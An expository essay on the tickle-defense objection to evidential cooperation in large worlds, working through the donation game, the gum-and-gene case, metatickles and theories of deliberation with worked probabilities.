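# The tickle-defense objection to evidential cooperation in large worlds

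## Background: cooperation at a distance and the tickle defense

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is an idea from decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. It concerns agents too far apart to ever affect one another. Defenders of ECL hold that such agents still have a reason to help with one another's aims. An agent that helps gains evidence that distant agents who decide in the same way are helping too, and some of those agents can serve its aims. The tickle-defense objection holds that helping provides no such evidence, because an agent that knows how it makes decisions already knows whatever its act could have revealed about others who decide as it does. If the objection is right, the agent loses this reason to help.

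The objection takes its name and reasoning from an argument of the early 1980s that had nothing to do with distant agents. That argument was meant to defend evidential decision theory, the theory of choice on which ECL most naturally rests.

### Acts as evidence and acts as causes

To find an act's expected utility, one lists the ways things might turn out, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the results. The probabilities have to depend on the act somehow, or studying for an exam could never look better than not studying. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses conditional probabilities. For an act A and the possible states of the world S, with U for utility,

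EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A & S)

where P(S | A) is P(S & A) divided by P(A), or how confident the agent is in S on the supposition that it does A. The rule is to choose the act with the highest score. Causal decision theory (CDT) puts a different probability in the same place, one that reflects only what the act would bring about. If the act has no influence on S, that probability is the same whatever the agent does.

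One event can be evidence of another without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where heads on one toss is evidence of heads on the next even though the first toss doesn't affect the second. The standard case in which this matters for choice is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A chooser can take a closed box alone or take both it and an open box containing a thousand. A predictor has already put either a million or nothing in the closed box, and it put the million there only if it foresaw that the chooser would take that box alone. Wolfgang Schwarz calculates in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that if the chooser is 95% confident in the prediction, EDT assigns a value of 950,000 to taking one box and 51,000 to taking both. CDT favors taking both, because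 the contents are already fixed and the open box adds a thousand in either case.

A prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike has the same structure. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, yet each can treat their own loyalty as evidence that the other will be loyal too.

### The donation game

The version that matters for ECL has more players, and Oesterheld (2017) adapts it in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* from a thought experiment by Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C (cooperate) or D (defect) without talking to one another. A player who answers C earns $2 for each of the other 19, and a player who answers D earns $5 for themselves. Everyone cares only about their own bank balance. The players learn from the letter that the game master picked them because they think in similar ways about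 strange problems like this one.

Suppose that k of the other players cooperate. A cooperator then receives 2k dollars and a defector 2k + 5, so defecting pays $5 more for every value of k. A lone defector receives $43 and a lone cooperator nothing. But if all 20 players defect for this reason, they get $5 each, while if all 20 cooperate, they get $38 each.

CDT recommends D, since one player's letter has no effect on k. For EDT the answer depends on how much a player's own choice indicates about the choices of the rest. Call this the evidential gap, δ:

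δ = P(another player cooperates | own choice is C) − P(another player cooperates | own choice is D)

Write p for the first of these probabilities and q for the second. The expected payoff of C is 19 × 2 × p, or 38p. The expected payoff of D is 38q + 5. So EDT recommends cooperating when 38p is greater than 38q + 5, which is to say when

38δ > 5, or δ > 5/38 ≈ 0.13.

Cooperating comes out ahead only if a player's own C raises the expected number of other cooperators by more than two and a half. With 19 exact copies, δ is 1 and cooperating is $33 better than defecting. It is $2.60 better at δ = 0.2 and $1.20 worse at δ = 0.1. At δ = 0, both theories recommend defecting. If some of the 19 resemble the player more than others do, δ is the average over all of them. The calculation holds even if the others do not choose independently of one another.

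To explain why δ should not be zero, Oesterheld starts with exact copies in identical rooms, who must give the same answer if they are deterministic. He then gradually introduces small differences, such as one player having lost a childhood memory or having received the letter in Arial rather than Times New Roman. These differences do not affect the reasoning, so a player's own answer remains a good guide to the others' answers. Hofstadter compared the players to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13. The children work out the answer rather than choose it, so a child who gets 39 can expect the same from everyone else who calculates properly. He called cooperation on these grounds superrationality. Oesterheld is more cautious about real people, and writes that even if he received such a letter, he would not think of his decision as nearly determining what the others do.

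### From twenty letters to a large universe

On Earth this reasoning seldom changes what anyone should do, because people usually have plenty of other evidence about how others behave, and their own conduct adds little to it. Oesterheld proposed applying the reasoning where other evidence is scarce and the number of players is enormous.

The universe is probably far bigger than the part anyone can observe. It may be spatially infinite or one of many universes, and either is enough for the argument. Some of its other inhabitants presumably face choices like ours and think about them as we do. They may still want different things, because agents with nearly any values can use the same method of deciding. For example, two agents can both follow EDT while one cares about art and the other about suffering. Agents can also sometimes do a great deal for someone else's values while giving up little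 of what they value themselves. As in the donation game, no one can influence anyone else's choice.

In Oesterheld's example, an agent who cares only about reducing suffering lives where little suffering remains. She can remove a bit more, which is worth 1 by her own values, or build a flourishing society, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere with broader values. Far away, an agent who cares about art and interesting lives has run out of easy ways to add to them, but could easily relieve a great deal of misery. If the two make decisions in similar ways, the first agent's choice to help is evidence that the second will help too. Let δ be how much more likely the second agent is to help given that the first helps than given that she doesn't. If their payoffs are symmetric, the first agent gives up 1 by helping but expects 100δ more from the second, so helping is worthwhile when δ is above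 one percentage point. With more such counterparts, a smaller δ would be enough.

Oesterheld's original name for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) was multiverse-wide superrationality; the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the research records the change. ECL is easy to confuse with acausal trade, a kind of bargain in which one agent helps on condition that the other does, often after each has tried to simulate the other. The FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* explains that ECL requires only a correlation between the agents' choices, without any offer or condition.

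Oesterheld's paper is neutral between EDT and the other decision theories that allow this kind of cooperation. Several of the others define the link between two agents' choices by something other than conditional probability. The tickle-defense objection bears most directly on the evidential version, in which the case for cooperation depends entirely on δ.

### Screening off

A conditional probability depends on what the agent already knows, and so does δ. Oesterheld shows this with a variant of the donation game. A player has written a C on her postcard and takes it to the post office. The clerk, who has watched these games for years and can predict the replies almost perfectly, tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Before she met him, her own choice was her best clue to theirs. Now she expects about one other cooperator whether she posts a C or a D. Her δ has dropped to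 roughly zero, although the players are as similar as they were before.

The general notion is screening off. A piece of knowledge K screens off A from B when

P(B | K & A) = P(B | K).

Once K is known, learning A no longer changes the probability of B. For someone who doesn't know K, A may still be weak or strong evidence about B, just as the postcard was good evidence before the clerk spoke.

### Chewing gum and the gene

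EDT's critics have long had a family of cases in which acting on evidence looks foolish. The one Oesterheld quotes comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. A study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of those who do not chew. A follow-up study then finds that most chewers carry a gene, CGTA, and gives these death rates:

| | Gene present | Gene absent |
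|---|---|---|
| Chew gum | 89% | 8% |
| Don't chew | 99% | 11% |

Chewers do better in both columns because gum kills the bacteria that form the abscesses. The gene makes people prone to abscesses and also inclines them to chew, which is why chewers as a group die so often. The figures are slightly inconsistent, since no mixture of 89% and 8% can average 90%, but this doesn't affect the argument. Nearly everyone concludes that one should chew.

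EDT seems to forbid chewing the gum. Suppose someone who has read both studies thinks there is a 90% chance that she has the gene if she chews and a 10% chance if she does not. Her probability of dying given that she chews is 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.08, about 81%. Given that she abstains, it is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.11, about 20%. Under EDT, she should therefore abstain, giving up real protection to avoid evidence that she has the gene.

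The tickle defense depends on how the gene gets people to chew. Presumably it makes them want gum. The people in the study did not know that gum protects the throat, so they must have chewed for some other reason, such as liking it. A person can notice a craving for gum, the "tickle", before she chews. If she feels it, she should already suspect that she has the gene, and if she doesn't, she should already be fairly hopeful that she lacks it. Either way, the craving screens off the act from the gene, so chewing gives her no further evidence about whether she has it.

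Let g be her probability of having the gene once she has noted whether she has a craving. Chewing no longer gives her evidence about the gene, so g is the same whether she chews or not. Her risk of death is 0.08 + 0.81g if she chews and 0.11 + 0.88g if she does not. The first is smaller for every value of g, so EDT now recommends chewing gum, as CDT already did. If she has a strong craving and g is 90%, chewing cuts her risk from about 90% to 81%. If she has no craving and g is 10%, chewing cuts it from about 20% to 16%.

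Ahmed (2014) devotes much of the fourth chapter of *Evidence, Decision and Causality* to cases of this sort and draws a lesson that applies well beyond them. EDT relies on the agent's own conditional degrees of belief. A statistical correlation in some population need not carry over to an agent who knows more about herself than the researchers knew about their subjects. The same holds for δ, which is also a degree of belief.

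In a commentary on that chapter, *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz identifies two assumptions in the argument, that the gene must work through a desire and that the agent must be able to tell what she desires. Bas van Fraassen had questioned the first, suggesting that the gene might instead affect whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking (the older examples use smoking rather than gum). Ahmed answers that the agent's real option is then *trying* to smoke, and trying is no evidence of the gene. Schwarz accepts this answer but is more worried about the second assumption. An agent can maximize expected utility without knowing what her utilities are, and many psychological theories allow for desires that people cannot detect in themselves.

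### The sprinkler

Oesterheld defends chewing gum without assuming that the agent notices a desire to chew. Suppose the reader of the studies decides against gum because she has applied EDT to the published figures. The people in the original study had never seen those figures, so the gene could not have influenced their choices through reasoning about the figures. Her abstaining therefore tells her little about whether she has the gene. Oesterheld compares this to a wet lawn. Wet grass is normally a sign of rain, but not to someone who knows that the sprinkler has been on, which is enough to explain it. Her decision corresponds to the wet grass, the gene to the rain, and EDT together with her knowledge of the study to the sprinkler. If abstaining is no longer evidence that she lacks the gene, she has no reason to avoid the gum.

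The logic differs slightly from that of the craving. A craving lies on the causal path from the gene to the act, whereas a sprinkler is a rival explanation for the wet grass. It weakens the evidence for rain only because it would have soaked the lawn whether or not it rained. Likewise, if people with the gene found it harder to act on the case for abstaining, then abstaining would still be some evidence of not having the gene.

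Schwarz reconstructs a similar argument by Ahmed as a *reductio*. Suppose that EDT tells a smoker to abstain because smoking is bad news, and that she knows this would be her only reason for abstaining. If she abstains, she learns only that she is moved by reasons of that kind, which is no evidence about whether she has the gene. So smoking is not bad news, which contradicts the supposition. Schwarz does not find this conclusive. He imagines a gene that makes the desire to smoke so overwhelming that every carrier smokes, and an agent who cannot tell by introspection whether she has that desire. For her, not smoking would be very good news. However, he is not certain that this story is coherent.

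### A defense of EDT

The tickle defense began as an attempt to help EDT. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Ellery Eells took the unusual position that an agent should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but that this was no reason to abandon conditional expected utility. Others who favored two boxes were building causal theories to get that answer. Eells argued that the old rule already gave it, and that the rule always agreed with CDT, in the medical cases and in general. In his treatment, the common cause is the agent's beliefs and desires, and her knowledge of them does the screening off (later writers speak of a "metatickle"). If he was right, EDT could do without any notion of causation and still never recommend a foolish act.

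Eells's conclusion is a problem for anyone who hopes to cooperate at a distance. Defecting is the better act in the donation game whatever the others do, so an EDT that always agrees with CDT defects there too. Ahmed also uses the tickle defense on EDT's behalf, but he doesn't conclude that EDT always agrees with CDT. By Schwarz's account, he dismisses most of the supposedly realistic Newcomb problems and keeps only versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where he takes EDT to recommend cooperation. Sylvester Kollin similarly cites both Eells and Ahmed to defend EDT against the medical cases in his part of the *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* FAQ, as part of an argument for taking ECL seriously.

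Oesterheld treats the two kinds of case differently because the gene causes the decision in the gum case, whereas he sees no common cause in the reasoning of players who think alike. He regards the correlation between these players as logical, because a decision procedure that yields C on one occasion yields C wherever else it runs on the same problem.

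## Stating the objection and finding what must be known

Oesterheld separates shared reasoning from shared genes to answer critics who think that anyone who cooperates because of a correlation must, to be consistent, also give up gum. The tickle-defense objection goes the other way, starting with an agent who chews gum because she knows herself well enough to see that chewing is no evidence of the gene. If self-knowledge can remove that correlation, it can presumably also remove the one between her choice and those of distant agents, and then she has no reason to help them.

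### A dilemma for EDT

Anyone who wants EDT to recommend both chewing gum and cooperating therefore has a problem. If an agent cannot observe what moves her to act, abstaining from gum may still be good news about her genes, and EDT may recommend that she abstain. If she can observe all of it, chewing gives her no new evidence about the gene, so she chews. But whatever makes her resemble the other players in the donation game is also part of what moves her to act. If she has observed that too, answering C gives her no new evidence about them, so she defects.

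Joe Carlsmith comes close to this in his 2021 essay *Can you control the past?*, although he has predictors and exact copies in mind rather than distant agents. He sees a tension between building a version of EDT for which the tickle defense always works and keeping EDT meaningfully different from CDT. An agent using such a version would have to update on everything that influences its decision, and Carlsmith is not sure how it would do that. He accepts that some people may be happy for the two theories to merge, even if EDT agents then take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defect against a deterministic twin. He is not happy with that result, because one-boxing and cooperating are a key reason for his interest in EDT.

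Philosophers have responded in two opposite ways. Eells welcomed the agreement with CDT. More recently, Huttegger argued in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that on an adequate model of deliberation, introspection can break the correlations between acts and states, which would bring EDT into line with CDT. Johannes Treutlein instead argues in *Did EDT get it right all along?* (2017) that EDT is right to recommend the equivalent of giving up gum in the medical cases, a recommendation for which it is notorious. If so, EDT never needed the tickle defense. Neither response is much use to a defender of ECL who also thinks that one should obviously chew the gum.

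None of these arguments is aimed at ECL. In the FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Kollin uses the tickle defense only to support EDT. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, criticizes ECL on other grounds, arguing that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. No one seems to have published the tickle-defense objection to ECL premise by premise, so what follows is a reconstruction.

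### The premises

Let K be some fact about how an agent and its distant counterparts make decisions.

1. EDT gives the agent an ECL reason to help only if δ is above zero, and the agent must calculate δ from everything it knows when it chooses.
2. K accounts for the whole correlation between the agent's act and the acts of its counterparts, so K screens off its act from theirs.
3. The agent knows K before it chooses.
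4. So δ is zero when the agent chooses (from 2 and 3).
5. So EDT gives the agent no ECL reason to help (from 1 and 4).

The conclusion follows if K stands for the same fact throughout. Premise 1 is hard for a follower of EDT to deny, because it only applies EDT's own definition to a case where the agent can't influence its counterparts. People with other theories can deny it, such as those who accept updateless choice, which means following the policy one would have chosen before receiving a piece of information. Oesterheld favors this for the player at the post office. If she had committed beforehand to cooperating whatever the clerk said, that would have been good news about players who think as she does, and he thinks she should act as though she had. But this defense goes beyond plain EDT, which is the objection's target.

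Premise 2 looks easy to satisfy. The agents never interact, so if their acts are correlated, the correlation must come from something they have in common. If some correlation remains once K is known, the objector can add more to K until none is left. But each addition makes premise 3 harder to satisfy, because the agent has to know all of K before choosing. The objection therefore needs a K that includes enough to remove the correlation but only what the agent already knows.

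### The donation game with one unknown

For example, suppose that in the 20-player donation game, K is equally likely to be high or low. Given the value of K, the players cooperate independently of one another, each with probability 0.9 if K is high and 0.1 if K is low.

For a player who does not know K, the chance that she and some other player both cooperate is 0.41, the average of 0.81 if K is high and 0.01 if K is low. Her own chance of cooperating is 0.5, so the probability that the other player cooperates, given that she does, is 0.41/0.5, or 0.82. By the same reasoning, it is 0.18 given that she defects. The evidential gap δ is the difference, 0.64, well above the 0.13 at which cooperating becomes worthwhile.

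If she learns K, the other player's chance of cooperating is 0.9 or 0.1 whatever she does, and δ is zero. Her expected payoffs are as follows.

| What the player knows | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|
| K is high | $34.20 | $39.20 |
| K is low | $3.80 | $8.80 |
| Nothing about K | $31.16 | $11.84 |

Defecting is better by exactly $5 whether K is high or low, yet cooperating is better by $19.32 when she doesn't know which it is. These results are consistent because her choice changes how likely she should think each value of K is. If she cooperates, K is high with probability 0.9, so her expected payoff is 0.9 × 34.20 + 0.1 × 3.80 = $31.16. If she defects, K is high with probability only 0.1, so her expected payoff is 0.1 × 39.20 + 0.9 × 8.80 = $11.84. The death rates in the gum study have the same pattern.

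Under EDT, a player who learns about K should defect whether the news is good or bad. If she learns that K is high, she can expect about 17 of the other 19 players to cooperate, but she should still defect. Oesterheld makes the same point about his postal clerk. If the clerk had told every player that all the others had cooperated, this would still have given each of them reason to defect. Oesterheld calls this kind of information harmful overall, although any single player would be glad to have it.

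So far we have given K two possible values without saying what it represents. Its meaning determines whether a player could learn its value before choosing, and the same numbers fit two very different interpretations.

### When K is a disposition

Suppose the game master has picked 20 people of the same temperament. Either all of them are trusting and nine in ten cooperate, or all are wary and one in ten do. A player can learn her own temperament by noticing whether she feels inclined to trust the others when she reads the letter, much as the gum chewer notices a craving. If she finds that she is trusting, she can infer that the others are too. She then expects 17 of the others to cooperate whichever letter she sends, and defecting is worth $5 more. Here premises 2 and 3 are both true, and the objection succeeds.

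Carlsmith borrows an everyday example of this from Ahmed. Someone wakes up with all her clocks broken and wonders whether to run to work. People who run to work tend to be late already, but many of them run because they know they are late, and she doesn't know whether she is. Once she has taken into account her own reasons for running, including any hunches about the time, her running is no further evidence of how late she is.

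The story of the trusting players has a problem, though, if the other 19 also examine themselves, do the same calculation and act on it. They will all defect, so it will no longer be true that nine in ten trusting people cooperate, and everyone will get $5. The figure of 0.9 holds only if most of the others follow their temperament without doing the calculation, in which case they are not deciding the way she is. The objection therefore works best against a correlation that rests on shared temperament. Defenders of ECL rely instead on a correlation between agents who reason about the problem in the same way.

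### When K is an output

In the other story, all 20 players use the same procedure to choose a letter, and it outputs either C or D. Through carelessness, each player has a one in ten chance of sending the opposite letter, independently of the others. K is now the procedure's output, high if it is C and low if it is D. A player who has not yet worked out the output thinks C and D are equally likely, so δ is again 0.64.

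Suppose she can state the procedure's rule, list the beliefs and desires that she feeds into it, and be certain that the other 19 use it too. She still doesn't know whether it yields C or D for this letter. Until she works that out, she gives each output a probability of one half, and cooperating is still worth $31.16 against $11.84. Her δ falls to zero only when she learns the output. Similarly, one of Hofstadter's schoolchildren may know the rules of long division perfectly and know that the whole class uses them, but still has to do the division to find out that everyone will get 39.

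Her evidence comes from knowing the procedure. If she had no idea how she decides, or whether the others decide the same way, she would have little reason to treat her answer as a guide to theirs.

This distinction is lost in ordinary probability theory, which requires a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows logically from what she knows. A reasoner who met that standard and knew both a deterministic procedure and its inputs would also know the output. For her, K could be the procedure and its inputs, and premises 2 and 3 would both be true. But a reasoner who has to work out the output can know the procedure and its inputs before she knows the output.

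Much of what people learn through introspection is also irrelevant here, because players can share a procedure without sharing much else. *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, a reply to Carlsmith's essay, points out that cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma requires only that several agents run the same decision algorithm, which is much smaller than an entire mind. A player may know her tastes, memories and temper in great detail, but the other players may share none of them. For δ to vanish, she needs to know the result of the one piece of reasoning she shares with them.

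Where the reconstructed argument might fail depends on whether K is the procedure or the output. If K is the procedure, premise 3 is plausible but premise 2 is false, because δ is still 0.64 once K is known. If K is the output, premise 2 is true, but premise 3 becomes a substantial claim about what an agent can know before choosing. Saying only that an agent "knows how it decides" blurs the two and makes the objection seem to rest on a weaker assumption than it does.

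The dilemma for EDT weakens in the same way. Carlsmith reports that Ahmed describes the tickle defense as the assumption that all the *inputs* to one's decision are transparent. Knowing the inputs is enough in the gum case, because the gene can affect the choice only through them, for example by causing a liking for gum. It is not enough in the donation game, where the players may have quite different tastes and aims, and their choices are correlated through the output of the reasoning they share. So an agent can know enough about herself to make chewing gum the better choice without knowing enough to make defecting better.

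Another of Carlsmith's cases separates knowing one's motives from knowing one's decision even more sharply. An accurate predictor writes to a homeowner asking for $1,000. She sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: she expects him to pay, or his house has termites, which would cost him a million. Once he has the letter, paying is very strong evidence that there are no termites, so EDT pays. Carlsmith thinks this is a serious mistake, and that the tickle defense does not help, since we can imagine that the homeowner has unlimited insight into his own motives. The predictor has forecast his decision, and he can know his motives without yet knowing what he will decide. Paying would be uninformative only if he already knew whether he was going to pay. The case shows that evidence can survive introspection, but it should also worry defenders of EDT, because here that evidence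 leads EDT to make a bad choice.

### Testing the reply from logical correlation

In his own reply, Oesterheld instead distinguishes correlations that come from a common cause, as in the medical cases, from logical correlations. He argues that one may ignore the first kind and still take the second seriously. He names two theories that do this, a variation of CDT by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn and Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. Both recommend chewing gum and cooperating with similar reasoners.

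Under timeless decision theory, a single rule can recommend both. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky describes a causal graph that includes the unknown outputs of known computations alongside ordinary events. The agent first conditions on the known starting conditions of its own computation, which screens off whatever influenced them. It then evaluates an option by setting the computation's output to that option and working out what would follow. The gene comes before the computation, so setting the output to "chew" does not change the gene's probability. In the donation game, all 20 players' letters depend on the computation, so setting its output to C changes what the agent expects from all of them.

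However, this graph also shows a weakness in Oesterheld's reply. If the output belongs in the graph, with an arrow from it to each player's letter, then it is a common parent of all the letters, just as the gene is a common parent of gum chewing and abscesses. Once a common parent of this kind is known, it screens off its effects from one another, whether it is a stretch of DNA or a fact about what a procedure yields. In the donation game, δ then falls from 0.64 to zero in either case.

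Oesterheld himself gives an example of a logical correlation that disappears once you know the relevant fact. Omega, a perfect predictor, has predicted your behavior and tells you that the 100th digit of π is 7 if you raise your arm and 1 if you don't. Oesterheld says you can in a sense decide what the digit is if you don't know it, but not once you do. The digit is in fact 7, counting the 3 at the front. Someone who knows this learns nothing about π by raising her arm. If Omega is right, she can only conclude that she will raise it.

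The reply is therefore sound for theories that treat causal and logical correlations differently. An agent using timeless decision theory sets the output instead of conditioning on it, so the result of the calculation doesn't depend on how likely the agent already thought that output was. EDT can't do this because it uses only conditional probabilities, which depend on what the agent knows and not on whether the correlation is causal or logical.

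Still, the contrast helps a follower of EDT somewhat, because it affects when she can learn K. A gene exists before she begins to deliberate, and she can detect it from a craving she notices at the outset. But she deliberates in order to find out a procedure's output. If she could find it out only by making the choice, premise 3 would be false, and her choice would still give her evidence about the others.

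## Checking whether an agent can know its output before it chooses

Eells believed that an agent who deliberates carefully enough will know, before she acts, everything her act could have told her. He started from a claim about how a hidden cause can influence a rational agent, which is only by giving her beliefs and desires that make some act look best. Let T be a full description of her beliefs and desires (the metatickle), G the hidden cause and A the act. Then

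P(A | T & G) = P(A | T & not-G).

Once she knows T, the hidden cause G makes no further difference to how likely she is to do A. Independence is symmetric, so her doing A is no evidence of G or of anything else G causes.

Khan (2023) sets out this derivation in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* and notes that Eells also assumed the hidden cause would not work by changing the agent's decision rule. Eells thought that whatever had made her rational would overwhelm any such influence. In the donation game, though, the decision rule is what the players have in common, so T must include it. A player who knows her rule may still not know which letter it yields.

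### Deliberating in a loop

Eells's account of deliberation partly fills this gap. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, describes it as a loop. The agent calculates the expected utility of each act and leans toward one of them. Her leaning is evidence about the world because her acts are. She updates on it, recalculates, perhaps leans differently, and repeats the process until nothing changes. Eells argued that her acts would then no longer be evidence of anything they do not cause.

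An undecided player in the donation game begins to lean toward C. Her leaning suggests that the shared procedure yields C, so she now expects more of the others to cooperate, whichever letter she sends. If this made her certain of C, then under EDT she should switch to D.

Richard Jeffrey, who developed the version of EDT that Eells was defending, made a similar point about the prisoner's dilemma. He wrote that a prisoner who knows his decision as deliberation ends knows nearly as much about the other prisoner's choice as he will after acting. Jeffrey turned this into a test, which counts an act as ratifiable if it still looks at least as good as the alternatives once one supposes that one has finally decided on it. In the donation game, D passes and C fails, because a player who has settled on C would do $5 better by sending D.

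Bas van Fraassen found an exception. If whatever makes one prisoner depart from his final decision might make the other do so too, then one prisoner's act is still evidence about the other's, even after the decision is known. In that version, only cooperation passes the test. The case persuaded Jeffrey to give up the test as a general rule. Sobel finds the case far-fetched, because only accidents such as a cerebral hemorrhage come between a final decision and an act, and nobody expects these to strike both prisoners together.

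### Nearly certain is not enough

David Lewis granted that the tickle defense works for a fully rational agent, but he thought that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Something besides beliefs and desires may influence such a person's choices, or she may be unable to tell how strong her beliefs and desires are before she acts. Lewis meant this as a criticism of EDT, which might still give her bad advice in the medical cases. For ECL, it means that an ordinary player may still have some evidence about the others, whether or not an ideal player would. Huttegger replies that theories should be compared in their best versions, and that CDT is also hard to use, since it requires identifying and weighing all the relevant causal relationships.

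Brian Skyrms raised a problem that affects even the ideal agent. He accepted Eells's assumptions and asked where her deliberation would end. In his model, an agent grows more confident that she will do whichever act currently has the higher expected utility. As she approaches certainty about her choice, the evidence that her act provides shrinks to nothing. Someone who starts undecided in Newcomb's problem will lean toward taking one box, since her choice is still strong evidence about what is in it. As she becomes surer that she will take one box, the evidence weakens until the two options look equally good. She stops there, almost sure that she will take one box but with what Skyrms called "nagging Eellsian doubts". Only someone who is already very confident that she will take both boxes ends up certain of it.

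The donation game works the same way. Let r be a player's probability that the shared procedure yields C, and suppose as before that each player has an independent one in ten chance of sending the wrong letter. Then

δ = 0.64r(1 − r) / (0.09 + 0.64r(1 − r)).

| Confidence that the procedure yields C | δ | Advantage of C over D |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | $19.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | $9.83 |
| 97% | 0.17 | $1.52 |
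| 99% | 0.07 | −$2.50 |
| 100% | 0 | −$5.00 |

The two letters are equally good when r is about 97.8% or about 2.2%. Under Skyrms's rule, a player who starts between these figures becomes steadily more confident of C and stops at 97.8%. A player who starts below 2.2% becomes certain that she will defect. So with these payoffs, the objection works only if the player is almost certain of the output. A player who is 90% sure of it still has good reason to cooperate.

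### How the correlation could break

Eells answered Skyrms by adding an urgency to act, which would end the agent's indecision. Huttegger objects that this urgency is not part of the agent's preferences, so Eells had in effect proposed a new decision theory. Huttegger's own solution changes how the evidence disappears.

In Skyrms's model, the evidence vanishes only as the agent becomes certain of her act. Huttegger separates the two processes. His agent keeps learning about her own attitudes while she deliberates, and as she does, the probability of the million given one box and its probability given two boxes move toward each other. Once they meet, they stay equal. An agent may therefore lean toward one box at first and then turn back. When the two options look equally good, Skyrms's agent stops deliberating, but Huttegger's continues because her act is still evidence about the boxes and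 she may have more to learn about herself. Eventually she becomes certain that she will take both. For this to happen, the evidence only has to become weak enough for two boxes to look better. In the donation game, δ would have to fall below 0.13.

Huttegger's result holds only if deliberation produces new information, which it may fail to do if the agent keeps returning to the same thoughts. She also has to act with what he calls integrity, meaning that her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule that she regards as correct. If she thinks that hidden factors influence her, or that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does, the correlation may survive. He does not consider such beliefs irrational, but he thinks an agent who holds them does not see herself as fully effective.

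These conditions could hold in a donation game where the players are linked by temperament, since a player can learn that she is trusting long before she settles on a letter. It is harder to see how Huttegger's process would work where the link is the output. In that case δ depends on r by the formula above, and is zero only when r is 0 or 1. A player who is sure that the others use her procedure can lower δ only by getting closer to finding the output, however well she knows her attitudes. Skyrms's assumption fits this case better.

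How the correlation breaks can also affect the agent's choice, as Khan shows with a problem called Death in Damascus. Death, who reliably predicts people's movements, has told Tereza that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Surviving is worth 10 to her, and fleeing reduces her payoff by 1. Whichever city she chooses, she has reason to wish she had chosen the other. Khan calculates that she is indifferent when the probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays and the probability that he is there if she flees add up to 0.9. Suppose that deliberation breaks the correlation by raising one probability and lowering the other by the same amount until they are equal. Their sum stays the same, so Tereza flees if it started below 0.9 and stays if it started above. If the correlation broke in a different way, she could choose differently.

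Sobel's popcorn problem has a similar moral. A moviegoer is nearly sure that the popcorn is sold out. She also believes that a subliminal message will send her to the lobby if and only if there is popcorn, so going would be strong evidence that there is some. Eells's loop makes her more and more confident that she will go, and therefore that there is popcorn. By the end, going would give her no further evidence, but she has already convinced herself to make a pointless trip.

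Neither difficulty applies to the donation game. In both examples the better act depends on the state of the world, but in the donation game D pays $5 more whatever the other players do. Khan finds that in problems structured like Newcomb's, indifference depends on the difference between two conditional probabilities. Any process that removes the difference therefore leads to the same choice. The donation game has this structure too, since a player is indifferent when δ = 5/38. If the correlation disappears before a player chooses, she defects, regardless of what removed it.

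### Deliberating as calculating

A defender of ECL can reply that a player computes the output by deliberating, so she has already chosen by the time she knows it. On this view, her δ is well above zero until she decides.

The problem arises after the player reaches a conclusion but before she posts the letter. If she concludes that she should send C, notices that she now knows the output, and applies EDT again, it recommends D. But if the other players use the same procedure, they reconsider too, so C was only an intermediate step and the real output is whatever they conclude after reconsidering. An EDT agent who reconsiders every time she reaches a conclusion can never settle on C, since being certain of C makes D better by $5, but she can settle on D, because being certain of D gives her no reason to change. Cooperation therefore requires a procedure whose first conclusion is final.

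James Joyce, whom Huttegger follows on this, holds that a fully rational decision has to use all the available information, which is a reason for the agent not to stop deliberating there. Brad Armendt allows an agent to stop when further thought would take too much time or effort, but in the donation game one more step of thought takes very little of either.

A commenter on the FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* points out that an agent may closely resemble another except that only she reasons about ECL, and that this difference might destroy the correlation between them. She needs the outcomes of the decision processes they are both running now to be correlated, and the correlation has to hold even after she takes it into account. By the same logic, if her process ends with a check of its own conclusion, she can rely only on a correlation with agents whose processes end similarly.

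### An agent that defies its own predictions

One way to keep an agent from knowing its output is to build the ignorance into its decision rule. This idea comes up in the comments on *Exploiting EDT*, a forum post by Fallenstein (2014). The post describes how a researcher could get money from a stock-trading AI system that follows EDT. The system assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher, who can predict the system's behavior, finds out whether there is a scandal. She emails a request for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the system will pay, or there is a scandal and it will not pay. Once the email arrives, paying is a sign that there is no scandal, so EDT pays, much as it does in Carlsmith's termite case.

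Abram Demski applies the tickle defense to this example. If the argument for paying is sound, the system should be able to tell that it is the kind of agent that pays. It then already knows what the researcher predicted, so refusing would not be evidence of a scandal, and it should refuse. That contradicts the starting assumption. Demski finds this reasoning implausible, because a system that considers refusing is probably considering a world in which the argument for paying fails.

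He then imagines a system with an additional rule, which he calls a chicken rule. If the system can prove what it will do, it does something else, and otherwise it maximizes expected utility as usual. Such a system cannot predict that it will pay, because it does not know whether the rule will trigger, and so the tickle defense fails. In the donation game, for example, if a player with this rule proved that she would send C, she would send D, and the proof's conclusion would be false. A player who reasons soundly will therefore never find such a proof, and the rule will never trigger.

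However, the chicken rule does not protect her from strong evidence that falls short of proof. If she is 99% confident that her procedure yields C, she hasn't proved it, so the rule doesn't apply, but her δ has fallen to 0.07 and EDT recommends defecting. Keeping the evidence can also be a disadvantage, as in Fallenstein's example, where it costs the system $100 million. Demski points out that a system that knew of the scheme in advance would send the researcher's emails straight to its spam folder.

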